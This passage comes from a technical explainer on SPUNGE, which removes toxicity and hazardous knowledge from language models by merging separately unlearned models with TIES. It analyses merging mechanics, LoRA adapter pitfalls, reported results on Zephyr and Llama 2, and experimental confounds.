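| Sum of trimmed changes | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| TIES (λ = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Plain average | 0.43 | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.22 | −0.27 |

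At the first parameter, the sum is positive, so TIES drops the −0.3 and averages 0.9 and 0.7. At the second, fourth and fifth, only one model's change remains after trimming, and TIES keeps it at full size in the merged model. The plain average reduces those three changes to between 33% and 38% of their size.

The TIES result is also a much bigger step, with a length of 1.53, compared with 0.62 for the plain average and 1.29 for the longest of the three original vectors. But the two merged vectors point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, so multiplying the plain average by 2.4 would give nearly the same model. The directions may differ more with billions of parameters. Since a bigger step usually removes more toxicity but does more damage, comparing TIES with averaging is only fair if λ is chosen well for each.

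### When the merge discards a large change

At the third parameter, Model 1 has the largest change, 0.6, but the other two models' changes, −0.4 and −0.5, together outweigh it. The merged change is −0.45, opposite in sign to Model 1's. If raising this parameter was part of how Model 1 unlearned its type of toxicity, the merged model may lose part of that unlearning. A plain average would also lower the parameter, but only by 0.10.

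Small differences in training can also have a large effect on the merged change. If Model 1's change at this parameter were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the sum would be 0.05 and the elected sign would be positive. The merged change would go from −0.45 to 0.95, while the plain average would go only from −0.10 to 0.02. When the sum is close to zero, retraining a model on the same texts in a different order could reverse the sign of the merged change.

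Because the election adds up the sizes of the changes, a model with larger changes wins more conflicts. This partly brings back the dominance of large types that splitting was supposed to prevent. With the Wikipedia comments that Cho and colleagues used, separate runs with one pass over the data would give the obscenity model almost 18 times as many updates as the threat model, probably giving it a longer task vector and therefore a stronger vote. ToxiGen's five groups are closer in size, so the effect should be weaker there. An engineer could remove the effect by rescaling all the task vectors to the same length before merging. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* offers some theoretical support for this by proving that averaging two matrices with random directions does the least damage relative to their sizes when both are equally large.

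The drawback of keeping lone changes at full size is that some of them are noise. A run on a few hundred texts produces some changes that reflect quirks of those texts, and the other models may have no changes at the same parameters to offset them. Plain averaging over five models would shrink such a change to a fifth of its size, while TIES keeps it at full size if it is large enough to survive the trim.

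### The original experiments

Yadav and colleagues tested TIES on models that had each learned a different skill. They used image classifiers, T5 language models, and T0, a language model with (IA)³ adapters for eleven tasks. The models had at most three billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. On eight image-classification tasks, separate copies of a large vision model had an average accuracy of 94.2%. Merging the copies by plain averaging gave 79.6%, and merging them with TIES gave 86.0%.

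Tests on individual T0 adapters checked whether trimming is safe. Keeping only the largest 20% of each adapter's changes left average performance about the same. Randomly reversing the signs of these large changes ruined performance, while doing the same to the small ones did far less harm. The main argument for trimming is therefore that most small changes contribute little to the skill but can still dilute or contradict other models' changes.

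The share of parameters with a sign conflict rose with the number of models, even after trimming. Some of this increase would happen with models that had nothing to do with one another. If each of n models keeps a random 20% of its changes and their signs are random too, the chance of a conflict at any one parameter is

1 − 2 · 0.9ⁿ + 0.8ⁿ

which is 2% for two models, 15% for five and 46% for eleven. A rising number of conflicts is therefore not by itself evidence that the tasks are incompatible. For SPUNGE, it means that a finer split brings more conflicts even if the types of toxicity don't interfere with one another.

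Yadav and colleagues also removed one step at a time and measured the loss in average score:

| Step removed | T5-base | T0 with (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Trim | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Elect | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Disjoint mean | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Scaling (λ fixed at 1) | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Every step helped, but choosing λ helped most. This fits the worked example, where TIES differed from averaging mainly in the size of the update. Trimming hardly mattered for the (IA)³ adapters, which have few parameters.

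Sign election was also the step with the most room for improvement. On the eleven T0 tasks, TIES scored 66.4 with its own elected signs. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained jointly on all the tasks and changed nothing else, the score rose to 72.0. The jointly trained model scored 73.1, so wrong signs accounted for 5.6 of the 6.7 points between TIES and joint training.

Merging is usually meant to avoid joint training, so these better signs are seldom available. They could be available in SPUNGE, since Kadhe and colleagues already ran joint unlearning for comparison. An engineer could combine the signs from that run with the sizes of the changes from the separate runs, though Kadhe and colleagues did not try this.

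All of these experiments merged skills, where a model can do slightly worse on one of eleven tasks and still have a good average. In unlearning, a merged model that again produces hostile text about one of five groups has failed for that group, even if its average toxicity rate is low. Keeping only the top 20% of changes may also not be enough for unlearning. If the entries of a task vector follow a bell curve, the largest 20% account for about 65% of its squared length. The remaining 35% did not matter in the T0 adapters, but some of the small changes in an RMU task vector may protect the model's performance on ordinary text, so trimming them could do damage that a toxicity test can't detect.

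### Subtracting before or after the merge

With TVN, merging unlearned models is more similar to merging models that have learned skills than it seems. Let v_1 to v_n be the toxic task vectors, each from a copy of the model that has learned to produce one type of toxic text. SPUNGE subtracts each vector from the base model and merges the resulting models, so it merges the vectors −v_1 to −v_n. The alternative is to merge the toxic vectors first and subtract the result once.

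Both orders give the same model. Reversing every sign doesn't affect absolute values, so the trim keeps the same entries. The sum at each parameter changes sign, and so does the elected sign. The same models therefore agree with it, and their average has the same size and the opposite sign. In short,

TIES(−v_1, …, −v_n) = −TIES(v_1, …, v_n)

and therefore

θ_base + λ · TIES(−v_1, …, −v_n) = θ_base − λ · TIES(v_1, …, v_n)

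Doubling all the vectors doubles the merged result, so if every run uses the same TVN constant, only the product of that constant and TIES's λ matters. Using different constants for different types would also change the sign election, since some vectors' votes would count for more.

The merge in SPUNGE with TVN is therefore an ordinary merge of skills, where each skill is writing one type of hateful text, so the findings on skills are more relevant to it than to SPUNGE with RMU. The equation also implies that an engineer could check the merge before subtracting anything, by adding the merged toxic vector to the base model and testing whether the result is hostile toward all five groups. If it is hostile toward only four, the merge has probably lost most of the fifth group's vector, and subtraction is unlikely to remove that type of toxicity. Passing the check wouldn't guarantee success, because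 a vector that adds toxicity doesn't always remove it when subtracted. The check isn't possible with RMU, which never produces a toxic model.

The equation can fail where a parameter's entries sum to exactly zero. PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used LoRA library, gives such a parameter a positive sign, as the source code in *merge utils* shows. Suppose two toxic vectors have the entries 0.5 and −0.5. Merging gives 0.5, and subtracting that lowers the parameter by 0.5. If the engineer reverses the signs first, the entries become −0.5 and 0.5. The merge again gives 0.5, and adding that raises the parameter by 0.5.

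TIES normally elects the sign with the larger total size, so exact ties are rare, but PEFT also has an option called "frequency" that counts only how many models have each sign. For the changes 0.9, −0.2 and −0.3, the standard method elects a positive sign and returns 0.9, while counting elects a negative sign and returns −0.25. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* recommends counting because it often gave better results. With two models, though, every conflict is a tie under counting, and PEFT always keeps the positive change, however small. The result at every conflicting parameter then depends on whether merging or subtracting comes first. The standard method is therefore the better choice for repeating the two-subset experiments, and it is also the one in the algorithm of Kadhe and colleagues.

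### How much the trim removes

Trimming to the top 20% of entries may have no effect in SPUNGE. On Zephyr, an RMU task vector is zero outside three layers, which hold at most about 9% of the model's parameters. If TIES ranks entries across the whole network, that 20% will contain every change RMU made, plus zeros. Discarding four fifths of the changes would require setting k, the percentage of entries kept, to about 1.9%.

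The same applies to TVN on Zephyr. Kadhe and colleagues trained LoRA on the matrices that PEFT selects by default, which for this type of model are two of the attention matrices in each layer. These also contain about 9% of the parameters. On Llama 2 7B, the six adapted matrices in each layer contain about 88% of the parameters, so the same setting would discard about 77% of the changes. The amount trimmed at a given k can therefore range from nothing to most of the changes, depending on the model.

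Without an effective trim, sign conflicts become much more common. If five models all change the same parameters, with random signs, the signs conflict at 1 − 2 · 0.5⁵, or 94%, of them, compared with 15% after an effective trim. The signs in RMU's vectors probably match more often than random ones. If two of the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.35 and their entries follow a bell curve, their signs differ at about 39% of the parameters instead of 50%. But with five models, the signs would still conflict at most parameters, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the sign election.

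PEFT avoids the problem by trimming each matrix separately. A setting of 20% then keeps a fifth of the entries in every matrix that RMU changed, even if many other matrices contain only zeros. But if most of the unlearning happened in one matrix, PEFT still discards 80% of the changes there and keeps 20% of the less important ones elsewhere. Kadhe and colleagues describe keeping the largest elements of the task vector, which suggests that they ranked entries across the whole network.

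### Merging LoRA adapters

With LoRA, each run produces two thin matrices per adapted weight matrix, and an engineer can merge either their products B_tA_t or the thin matrices. Kadhe and colleagues' algorithm takes complete sets of weights as input, which amounts to merging the products. The result is a full-size matrix that no longer splits into two thin ones, because trimming and sign election treat each entry separately. This doesn't matter for SPUNGE, which adds the result to the base model. An engineer who wants a small adapter can use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the closest matrix of a chosen rank.

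The products of two adapters can also look unrelated even if the adapters learned the same thing. B starts at zero and A starts at random, so early in training the product BA can respond only to the r input directions that A picks out. A second adapter with a different random A responds to different directions. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, calculate that two such adapters would have a cosine similarity of about r/d, where d is the size of the layer's input, even if they received identical gradients. At rank 64 with 4,096 inputs, this is 1.6%. If the entries follow a bell curve, the two products then have the same sign at 50.5% of the parameters, barely more often than by chance.

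Their measurements agree with this. They trained 150 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different Wikipedia article, and the average similarity between two adapters was 0.0066. That is nearly four times what the formula gives at their lower rank, but the adapters are still almost at right angles to each other. In SPUNGE with TVN, TIES could therefore find sign conflicts nearly everywhere because the adapters started from different random values, even if all five types of toxicity called for the same change. Starting every adapter from the same A, as Zhang and colleagues did, would fix this. Kadhe and colleagues don't say whether they did.

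Merging the thin matrices separately saves memory, but it adds cross terms between different adapters and can also change the scale. Averaging the Bs and the As and then multiplying gives

(1/n²) · Σ_i B_iA_i + (1/n²) · Σ_{i≠j} B_iA_j

With five adapters, each adapter's own change is scaled by 1/25 instead of 1/5, and there are also 20 cross terms. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that for two adapters with unequal weights λ and 1 − λ, the weights become λ² and (1 − λ)².

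This mistake is easy to make and hard to notice. In an early version of their experiments, Pulici and colleagues averaged both matrices in this way and tested the merged adapters on questions about the articles, with the article in the prompt. The merged adapter's score, as a share of what each article's own adapter achieved, fell steadily from 0.82 with four articles to 0.62 with 32. They attributed this decline to merging itself. It disappeared after they divided each sum by √n instead of n, which gives each adapter's own change the correct weight of 1/n. The ordinary linear merge in PEFT version 0.18.1 already uses the correct scale. In an unlearning experiment, the same error would make merging appear to preserve general ability without reducing toxicity, because the merged change would be too small to have any effect.

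A third difficulty is specific to methods that compare signs. The signs in A and B are partly arbitrary, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, with 1×1 matrices, one adapter could have B = 2 and A = 3, and another B = −2 and A = −3. Both products are 6, so the adapters have the same effect, but averaging the Bs and the As separately gives zero. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) describes this cancellation for larger matrices, where equivalent adapters can differ by any rotation, and aligns the adapters with one another before averaging. When TIES processes the Bs and the As separately, it can detect a false conflict or miss a real one. Starting all the adapters from the same A should help here too, at least as long as training doesn't move the As far apart.

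Estimates of how much the cross terms reduce performance vary. *LoRA Merging with SVD* (2025) reports better results from merging products and attributes the difference to the cross terms, but Pulici and colleagues point out that its separate merge also had the wrong scale. With the scale corrected, cross terms lowered scores by about ten percentage points on the eight image tasks in *Decouple and Orthogonalize*. In the Wikipedia experiments, the loss was at most 0.035 of the score that the articles' own adapters achieved. Pulici and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that adapters trained on similar texts learn to use the same input directions, so the cross terms partly add back what the adapters share. If this is right, adapters for different types of toxicity would probably resemble the Wikipedia case more than the image tasks, since their texts share a style and purpose.

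The common software packages handle this differently, so "we merged the adapters with TIES" is an incomplete description:

- In PEFT, the option "ties" trims and merges the Bs and the As separately. The option "ties_svd" works on the products and compresses the result with SVD, which needs more memory and time.
- Arcee AI's *mergekit* merges complete models relative to a base model, so an engineer first adds each adapter to a copy of the base model. This corresponds to merging products.
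- The version in *Latent Merger* (2026) aligns the adapters, applies the TIES steps to the thin matrices, and then joins the matrices side by side instead of adding them, which avoids cross terms but makes the adapter larger.

The recommended settings also differ. Hugging Face's announcement of the PEFT methods suggests keeping 50% of the entries, while the example in its later guide, *Model merging*, keeps 20%. For subtraction, AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the manual for another adapter library, describes an option that applies negative weights only to B, as Zhang and colleagues do. The equation for reversed signs still holds because TIES reverses the sign of the merged B and leaves the merged A unchanged, which reverses the sign of their product.

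Even a correctly scaled merge can lose what is specific to each adapter. Pulici and colleagues also tested their merged adapters on filling in a missing fact without seeing the article. When the article was in the prompt, merges of 16 or more adapters kept 87–89% of the improvement that an article's own adapter brought over the base model. Without the article, they kept only 12–16%, whereas a single adapter trained on all the articles kept 94%. The three merging methods they tried, including TIES on the separate matrices, gave similar results. The merges mostly preserved a skill that all the adapters had learned, answering questions from a text. With the article in the prompt, even an adapter trained on an unrelated article provided 82% of the improvement.

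These figures don't carry over directly to SPUNGE, which merges only two or five models and subtracts what they have learned. But they suggest which parts of the unlearning the merge is most likely to weaken. All five toxic adapters probably share a general tendency to write contemptuously about people, so it should survive the merge. A stereotype that appears only in texts about one group is more like a fact from a single article, and the merged vector may contain too little of it for the subtraction to remove.

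## What splitting and merging achieved on toxicity

Kadhe and colleagues tested SPUNGE on Zephyr-7B and Llama 2 7B, two open models from 2023. In each test they compared it with a joint run of the same unlearning method on the whole forget set. The main experiment, with ToxiGen split into five targeted groups, gave these results:

| Model and method | Toxicity rate | Perplexity | Average of ten benchmarks |
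|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, base model | 20.48% | 7.62 | 65.72 |
| RMU, joint | 14.61% | 8.05 | 65.92 |
| RMU with SPUNGE | 9.89% | 8.03 | 65.97 |
| TVN, joint | 5.65% | 8.36 | 65.67 |
| TVN with SPUNGE | 3.88% | 8.66 | 65.53 |
| Llama 2 7B, base model | 15.95% | 5.97 | 56.29 |
| TVN, joint | 4.26% | 8.42 | 56.35 |
| TVN with SPUNGE | 2.96% | 7.88 | 55.72 |

SPUNGE had a toxicity rate 30–32% lower than the joint run in all three comparisons. The difference was 4.7 percentage points for RMU, 1.8 for TVN on Zephyr and 1.3 for TVN on Llama.

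The choice of unlearning method mattered more than splitting. On Zephyr, a joint run of TVN left fewer toxic completions than RMU did with SPUNGE. TVN also achieved most of its reduction without splitting. On Llama, it cut the toxicity rate by 73% in the joint run and by 81% with SPUNGE.

On Zephyr, perplexity stayed close to that of the joint runs. On Llama, it was lower than in the joint runs but still about a third higher than the base model's.

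The test prompts cover all 13 ToxiGen groups, so the five groups in the forget set can't account for the whole reduction. If Llama's toxic completions were spread evenly over the 13 groups, removing all of those about the five would cut the overall rate by only 38%. An 81% cut would then mean that at least about 70% of the toxic completions about the other eight groups disappeared too. Much of what SPUNGE changes is therefore probably common to hostility towards any group.

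Results for individual groups appear only as plots. On Llama, SPUNGE had a lower toxicity rate than the joint run for all five groups, and on Zephyr for most but not all of them. Each comparison uses few completions. In a test with 1,000 prompts spread evenly over 13 groups, each group would have about 77 prompts. A 4% toxicity rate would then mean about three toxic completions, so one more or one fewer could decide whether a group counts as improved.

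### Implicit and explicit toxicity

The second experiment used TVN on Llama 2 7B, with one subset of implicitly toxic statements from ToxiGen and one of openly toxic newspaper comments from Civil Comments. Kadhe and colleagues measured the result on two sets of prompts:

| Llama 2 7B | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.95% | 6.40% |
| TVN, joint | 8.42% | 3.17% |
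| TVN with SPUNGE | 4.81% | 1.97% |

SPUNGE's advantage over the joint run is larger here than in the split by group, at 43% on ToxiGen and 38% on RealToxicityPrompts. The RealToxicityPrompts figure is especially useful because neither subset came from that dataset, whereas in the main experiment ToxiGen supplied the forget set, the prompts and the classifier's training data.

But the joint run was a weak baseline. It left a toxicity rate of 8.42% on ToxiGen, about twice the 4.26% that joint TVN reached on the same model in the main experiment. Even SPUNGE's 4.81% is slightly worse than that earlier joint result. The training settings were the same, so the difference comes from the forget set, which here combined only the most toxic ToxiGen statements with the newspaper comments. On this measure, the choice of texts mattered at least as much as splitting them.

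The comments may have outnumbered the ToxiGen statements and dominated training, which would explain the joint run's poor result on ToxiGen. Separate runs would avoid this problem. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the two subsets, so this explanation is hard to check.

### The loss in mathematics

The averages over ten benchmarks look reassuring. In the second experiment, SPUNGE lowered Llama's average by about one point, from 56.29 to 55.23. The results on individual benchmarks are less even. The table gives Llama's accuracy in both experiments, in percent:

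| Benchmark | Base model | Joint, groups | SPUNGE, groups | Joint, implicit/explicit | SPUNGE, implicit/explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.01 | 8.11 | 9.47 | 11.44 | 4.16 |
| HellaSwag | 78.57 | 77.44 | 74.39 | 78.41 | 77.82 |
| PubMedQA | 68.40 | 71.00 | 69.80 | 70.20 | 70.20 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.97 | 44.34 | 42.72 | 40.40 | 41.23 |
| Average of all ten | 56.29 | 56.35 | 55.72 | 56.14 | 55.23 |

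The base model solved 198 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set. After the implicit/explicit experiment, the jointly unlearned model solved 151 and the SPUNGE model solved 55. SPUNGE's drop on GSM8K accounts for the entire fall in its average score from the base model, since its gains and losses on the other nine benchmarks almost cancel. GSM8K accounts for about 80% of the gap between SPUNGE's average and the joint run's.

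Such damage can also occur without splitting. In the main experiment, joint TVN reduced the number of solved math problems from 198 to 107, and SPUNGE reduced it to 125. The average after the joint run still rose slightly because scores improved on TruthfulQA and PubMedQA (questions about medical research). SPUNGE's lower average in that experiment came mainly from HellaSwag.

GSM8K is also the only one of the ten benchmarks that requires a model to write out a solution. The other nine, in their usual versions, compare the probabilities that the model gives to ready-made answers. TVN may have damaged the model's ability to write several connected steps, which those nine would hardly detect. Accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, was 29.41% both before unlearning and after SPUNGE. This fits the explanation but only weakly supports it, because guessing among MathQA's five options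 already gives 20%.

Kadhe and colleagues don't report perplexity for the implicit/explicit experiment, though it could have shown whether the model's writing had deteriorated more generally. Without it, the low toxicity rates are harder to interpret, because a classifier will usually label broken text as non-toxic.

Zephyr had no comparable loss. It solved 34.42% of the GSM8K problems before unlearning, 34.87% after RMU with SPUNGE and 33.43% after TVN with SPUNGE. This may be because the changed matrices hold at most about 9% of Zephyr's parameters but about 88% of Llama's. The models also differ in LoRA rank and original training, so the cause is unclear from this comparison.

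Merging can reduce a model's accuracy in mathematics even when unlearning is not the goal. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports the effect of adding four adapters to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one after another. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. With TIES set to keep half of the entries, GSM8K accuracy stayed within a standard error of the original. Including one defective adapter in the simple merge roughly doubled the drop in GSM8K accuracy, to 21.7 points.

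The loss in SPUNGE could likewise come from one bad run or from the merge. Testing the two unlearned models on GSM8K before merging them would show which. If both still solved about 150 problems, the merge would be the cause. If the model that unlearned the newspaper comments already solved only 55, an engineer could retrain it with gentler settings.

### Hazardous knowledge

For biology and cybersecurity, Kadhe and colleagues used only RMU on Zephyr, because TVN had failed in preliminary tests to remove the knowledge without too much damage to general performance. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell as follows:

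| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.55% | 43.63% | 58.15% |
| RMU, joint | 31.26% | 27.62% | 56.48% |
| RMU with SPUNGE | 27.57% | 26.47% | 55.83% |

The reported improvements over the joint run are 11.8% for biology and 4% for cybersecurity. These are percentages of the joint run's full accuracy, but a model that guesses scores 25% because each question has four options. The joint run had already brought the model within 6.3 points of guessing on biology and 2.6 points on cybersecurity. SPUNGE reduced these gaps to 2.6 and 1.5 points, removing 59% and 44% of the remaining gaps, respectively.

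SPUNGE's model correctly answered 47 fewer of the 1,273 biology questions than the jointly unlearned model, and 23 fewer of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. A difference of 23 could easily be chance, and the biology result is only somewhat stronger. MMLU accuracy fell by another 0.65 points.

### Whether splitting caused the improvement

SPUNGE differs from a joint run in the split, the merge and, on Zephyr, the training settings. The separate TVN runs used a learning rate five times higher, and the separate RMU runs made a second pass over the data, with early stopping.

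The higher learning rate is less unfair than it looks. Kadhe and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of its steps so that each update moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. The distance that a run can cover is therefore roughly

learning rate × number of updates

If the joint run used the same five subsets and the same batch size, each separate run had about a fifth as many updates. A learning rate five times higher makes up for this, so each Zephyr model could move about as far from the base model as the jointly trained one.

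For Llama, the paper gives a single learning rate, so each separate run probably changed the weights less than the joint run did. SPUNGE still had the lower toxicity rate, which is the paper's best evidence that the improvement doesn't come merely from training the separate models harder.

SPUNGE may have made a stronger edit overall than the joint TVN run, because TIES adds another strength setting, λ, after the separate runs have finished. The joint run had a fixed subtraction strength of 1. If Kadhe and colleagues tried several values of λ for the merge and kept the best, SPUNGE was tuned in a way the joint run was not. They report neither λ nor k, the share of entries that TIES keeps, so readers can't tell how large the merged change was or repeat the experiment exactly.

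A joint run of equal strength would address the problem directly. For TVN, this would need no further training. An engineer could multiply the joint task vector by 1.2, 1.5 or 2, measure toxicity and general ability each time, and compare SPUNGE with the models that reach its toxicity rate. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar control to compare unlearning tasks separately with unlearning them in sequence. It brings both to a similar level of forgetting before comparing the loss of general ability, which was greater in the sequential runs.

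The published results hint at what an equal-strength comparison might find. If SPUNGE were only a stronger version of the joint edit, it should do more damage wherever it removes more toxicity. With RMU on Zephyr, it removed more toxicity without visibly doing more damage. With TVN on Llama in the split by group, perplexity and GSM8K were both better than after the joint run, though HellaSwag was worse. These results suggest that SPUNGE has a benefit beyond added strength. In the implicit/explicit experiment, however, toxicity fell further but the model lost most of its remaining mathematical ability, and a joint run with a larger subtraction might have done the same.

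Training the separate models for longer can also make them harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) tested this on image classifiers for eight tasks, trained with LoRA for 8 to 2,048 steps. After long training, the merged models lost accuracy, whether the merge used averaging, task arithmetic or TIES. Higher LoRA ranks reduced this drop in accuracy. Kadhe and colleagues used rank 16 on Zephyr and rank 64 on Llama, so the merge may have been easier on Llama.

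It is also unclear whether the joint runs used the same texts as SPUNGE. Kadhe and colleagues describe choosing five groups and discarding statements rated below 3 as steps of SPUNGE, but they don't say whether they did the same for the joint runs in the main experiment. If the joint forget set included benign statements, TVN would have subtracted some ordinary language along with the toxicity. The implicit/explicit experiment doesn't have this problem, because its description makes clear that SPUNGE split the same set that the joint run used.

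None of the experiments divides the toxic texts at random into subsets of the same sizes, so we can't tell whether it helps to split them by the group they attack. If five random subsets gave Llama a toxicity rate near 2.96%, the benefit would come from training several models and combining them, and the texts wouldn't need group labels. If the random split did no better than the joint run, the benefit would come from the grouping.

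It is hard to predict how well a random split would work. Random subsets didn't help in the image tests by Zhao and colleagues, but those tests didn't use merging. Merging could make a random split more effective, because each model learns some accidental features of its own texts and merging can reduce them. The large effect on groups outside the forget set suggests that the labels may matter less than the name "split by group" implies.

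SPUNGE always uses TIES, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of splitting from the benefit of the merging rule. Averaging the same five models, with the strength adjusted to match, would separate the two. If the toxicity rate were similar, sign conflicts would hardly matter for these types of toxicity, but if it were much higher, the method would depend on how TIES handles them. Testing the five models before the merge would also show whether the merge lost anything. For example, if the model that unlearned hostility towards Muslims did better on that group than the merged model, the difference would measure the loss.

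The paper gives one number for each result, without error margins. Generating the completions involved no randomness, because the model always chose the most probable next token, but training depended on the random starting values of the LoRA matrices, the order of the texts and RMU's random vectors. Repeating each experiment with different random seeds would show how much the toxicity rate varies as a result.

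The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty. How much depends on the number of prompts, which Kadhe and colleagues don't state. The published rates don't correspond to whole numbers of completions out of the 792 statements in ToxiGen's human-rated test set. With 1,000 prompts, Llama would have produced about 43 toxic completions after joint TVN and 30 after SPUNGE. That gap of 13 would be weak evidence, because its standard error could be as large as 8.5. With 5,000 prompts, the gap would be about 65 and its standard error at most 19, which is much more convincing. The RMU result on Zephyr would be fairly strong even with 1,000 prompts, with about 146 toxic completions after joint RMU and 99 after SPUNGE.

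SPUNGE did better in every comparison of overall toxicity, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the results as a whole. But error margins affect how convincing a particular improvement is. When Zhao and colleagues split their images by memorisation, one method's score on the CIFAR-10 image set rose from 0.794 ± 0.035 to 0.900 ± 0.020, a clear improvement. Another method's score on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.545 ± 0.061 to 0.614 ± 0.037, but those ranges overlap.

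### Later tests of the idea

The SPUNGE paper seems to have no later version, and nobody seems to have independently repeated its toxicity experiments. ML Anthology's list of Swanand Kadhe's publications includes it only as a 2024 workshop paper. Two of the paper's authors also worked on SafeMERGE (2025), which addresses a different problem from unlearning. It merges selected layers to preserve a model's safety training when someone fine-tunes it.

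Atil and colleagues cite SPUNGE but did not run it on their four newer models. RMU barely reduced toxicity in those models, so SPUNGE with RMU would have had little to improve. TVN would be more promising to try.

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) supports the general idea of training models separately and then merging them. It compares models trained on a mixture of safety and general data with merges of models trained for each purpose. Merging with TIES reduced harmful output by 10.4% compared with mixing the data, and simple linear merging improved general performance by 8.6%. No single merge achieved both gains. The merge with the least harmful output, a TIES merge of models trained with DPO, lost 7.4% of its general performance.

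The same study also split its data by language, which is similar to SPUNGE's split by attribute. Training one model per language and merging them reduced harmful output by up to 6.6% and improved general performance by up to 3.8%, compared with training one model on all the languages. These models were trained to give safe answers, so the result may not apply to subtracting toxic behaviour.

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025), which cites SPUNGE, tested merging with more types. It used TIES to merge up to 12 copies of an image generator, each of which had unlearned one art style or one kind of object. The merged model kept its other abilities much better than a model that had unlearned the same concepts in sequence. It kept concepts close to the unlearned ones less well, such as other art styles when the targets were styles. For toxicity,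 the corresponding risk is that the model gets worse at handling harmless text about the targeted groups.

Joint unlearning also preserved other abilities much better than sequential unlearning. Its disadvantage was that every new request meant unlearning all the earlier concepts again. Merging avoids this repetition, but that advantage did not apply in the SPUNGE experiments because all the types were known at the start.

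When Lee and colleagues moved gradually from the original weights to the unlearned ones, many concepts stayed visually unchanged until a certain point and then disappeared abruptly. A merge that shrinks one model's change too much could therefore leave its concept intact. In a language model, the toxicity rate might still fall smoothly, because different prompts could reach that point at different strengths of the change. But if the merge had weakened the unlearning of one type of toxicity, the model could still give toxic responses to most prompts of that type while the overall rate looked good.

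They also found that models trained to replace different concepts with the same substitute had very similar weight changes, so the substitute mattered more than the concept it replaced. *MLUBench* (2026) offers a similar explanation for a successful merge of five adapters, added one at a time, in an image-and-text model. Each adapter had learned to refuse questions about different material, and they did not interfere destructively with one another, probably because all five had learned the same behaviour. These findings support using the same random vector for every RMU run in SPUNGE. TVN gives its models no common substitute, since each one only moves away from a different set of toxic texts.

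With many more types, the outcome can depend heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues used TIES to merge 50 adapters that had each unlearned private information about different people. On Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy on image questions fell from 89.0% to 39.5% for the material to be forgotten, but only from 88.6% to 78.8% for the material to be kept. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy fell more for the material to be kept (from 68.0% to 36.9%) than for the material to be forgotten (from 67.4% to 43.8%).

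## How TIES compares with other ways of merging for unlearning

Two papers from 2025 compare TIES with other merging rules for unlearning. TIES did worse than plain averaging in one paper but came first by a wide margin in the other. Neither paper concerns toxicity, and both merge several runs on the same forget set, whereas SPUNGE merges runs on different forget sets.

### Thirty runs on one forget set

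Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, start from the practical problem that the result of task vector negation depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings. In their tests, accuracy on the data to forget varied by up to 15 percentage points between settings. An engineer therefore fine-tunes perhaps 10 to 30 copies of the model and keeps only the one that works best.

NegMerge uses all of them. Every copy learns the same forget set, so Kim and colleagues assume that the forget set pushes a parameter in the same direction in every copy, and that mixed signs come from the settings. If n copies change parameter p by τ_1(p) to τ_n(p), the merged change is

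τ_merged(p) = (1/n) · Σ_t τ_t(p) if all n changes have the same sign, otherwise 0

NegMerge then subtracts λτ_merged from the original model. Unlike TIES, it has no trimming or sign vote, so a parameter's merged change is set to zero if even one copy changes it in the opposite direction from the others, however slightly.

They tested the rule on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. The model had to lose its ability to classify one of eight image datasets, covering subjects such as cars, textures and handwritten digits. Kim and colleagues chose λ so that the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a large general dataset. The table gives the average accuracy on the data to forget for three versions of CLIP, in percent:

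| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.13 | 55.49 | 65.19 |
| NegMerge | 20.76 | 19.24 | 17.32 |
| Plain averaging | 22.50 | 21.51 | 18.10 |
| Best single run | 23.63 | 20.64 | 19.17 |
| MagMax (largest change at each parameter) | 25.24 | 24.45 | 21.71 |
| TIES | 26.21 | 23.78 | 22.70 |

TIES forgot less than both plain averaging and the best single run on all three versions. It also kept slightly more ImageNet accuracy (61.08% on ViT-B/32, compared with 60.55% for averaging), so a gentler subtraction could explain part of the gap. But on the cars data and on SUN397, a set of photographs of places, TIES kept slightly less ImageNet accuracy than averaging and still left 2.3 and 2.4 points more accuracy on the data to forget.

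Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness of TIES to the number of parameters it changes. They froze some layers, so each run left 47.55% of the parameters unchanged. TIES left 51–52% unchanged, and NegMerge left 90–95%. This can't be the whole explanation, because averaging changes at least as many parameters as TIES and did better. TIES may also do worse because it can keep a large chance change from a single run at full size, whereas averaging divides it by 30. The trim removes little because, with 30 runs, nearly every parameter can be among the most changed in at least one of them.

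To test their assumption about signs, Kim and colleagues built one vector from only the parameters whose signs agreed across all runs and another from only those whose signs conflicted. On ViT-B/32, average accuracy on the eight datasets fell from 48.1% to 20.8% with the agreeing parameters, 27.0% with the conflicting ones, and 22.5% with the average of all parameters. The conflicting parameters were the least effective, but they still lowered accuracy by 21.1 points. A parameter counts as conflicting even if 29 of the 30 runs agree, so this group must contain many changes that the forget set did cause.

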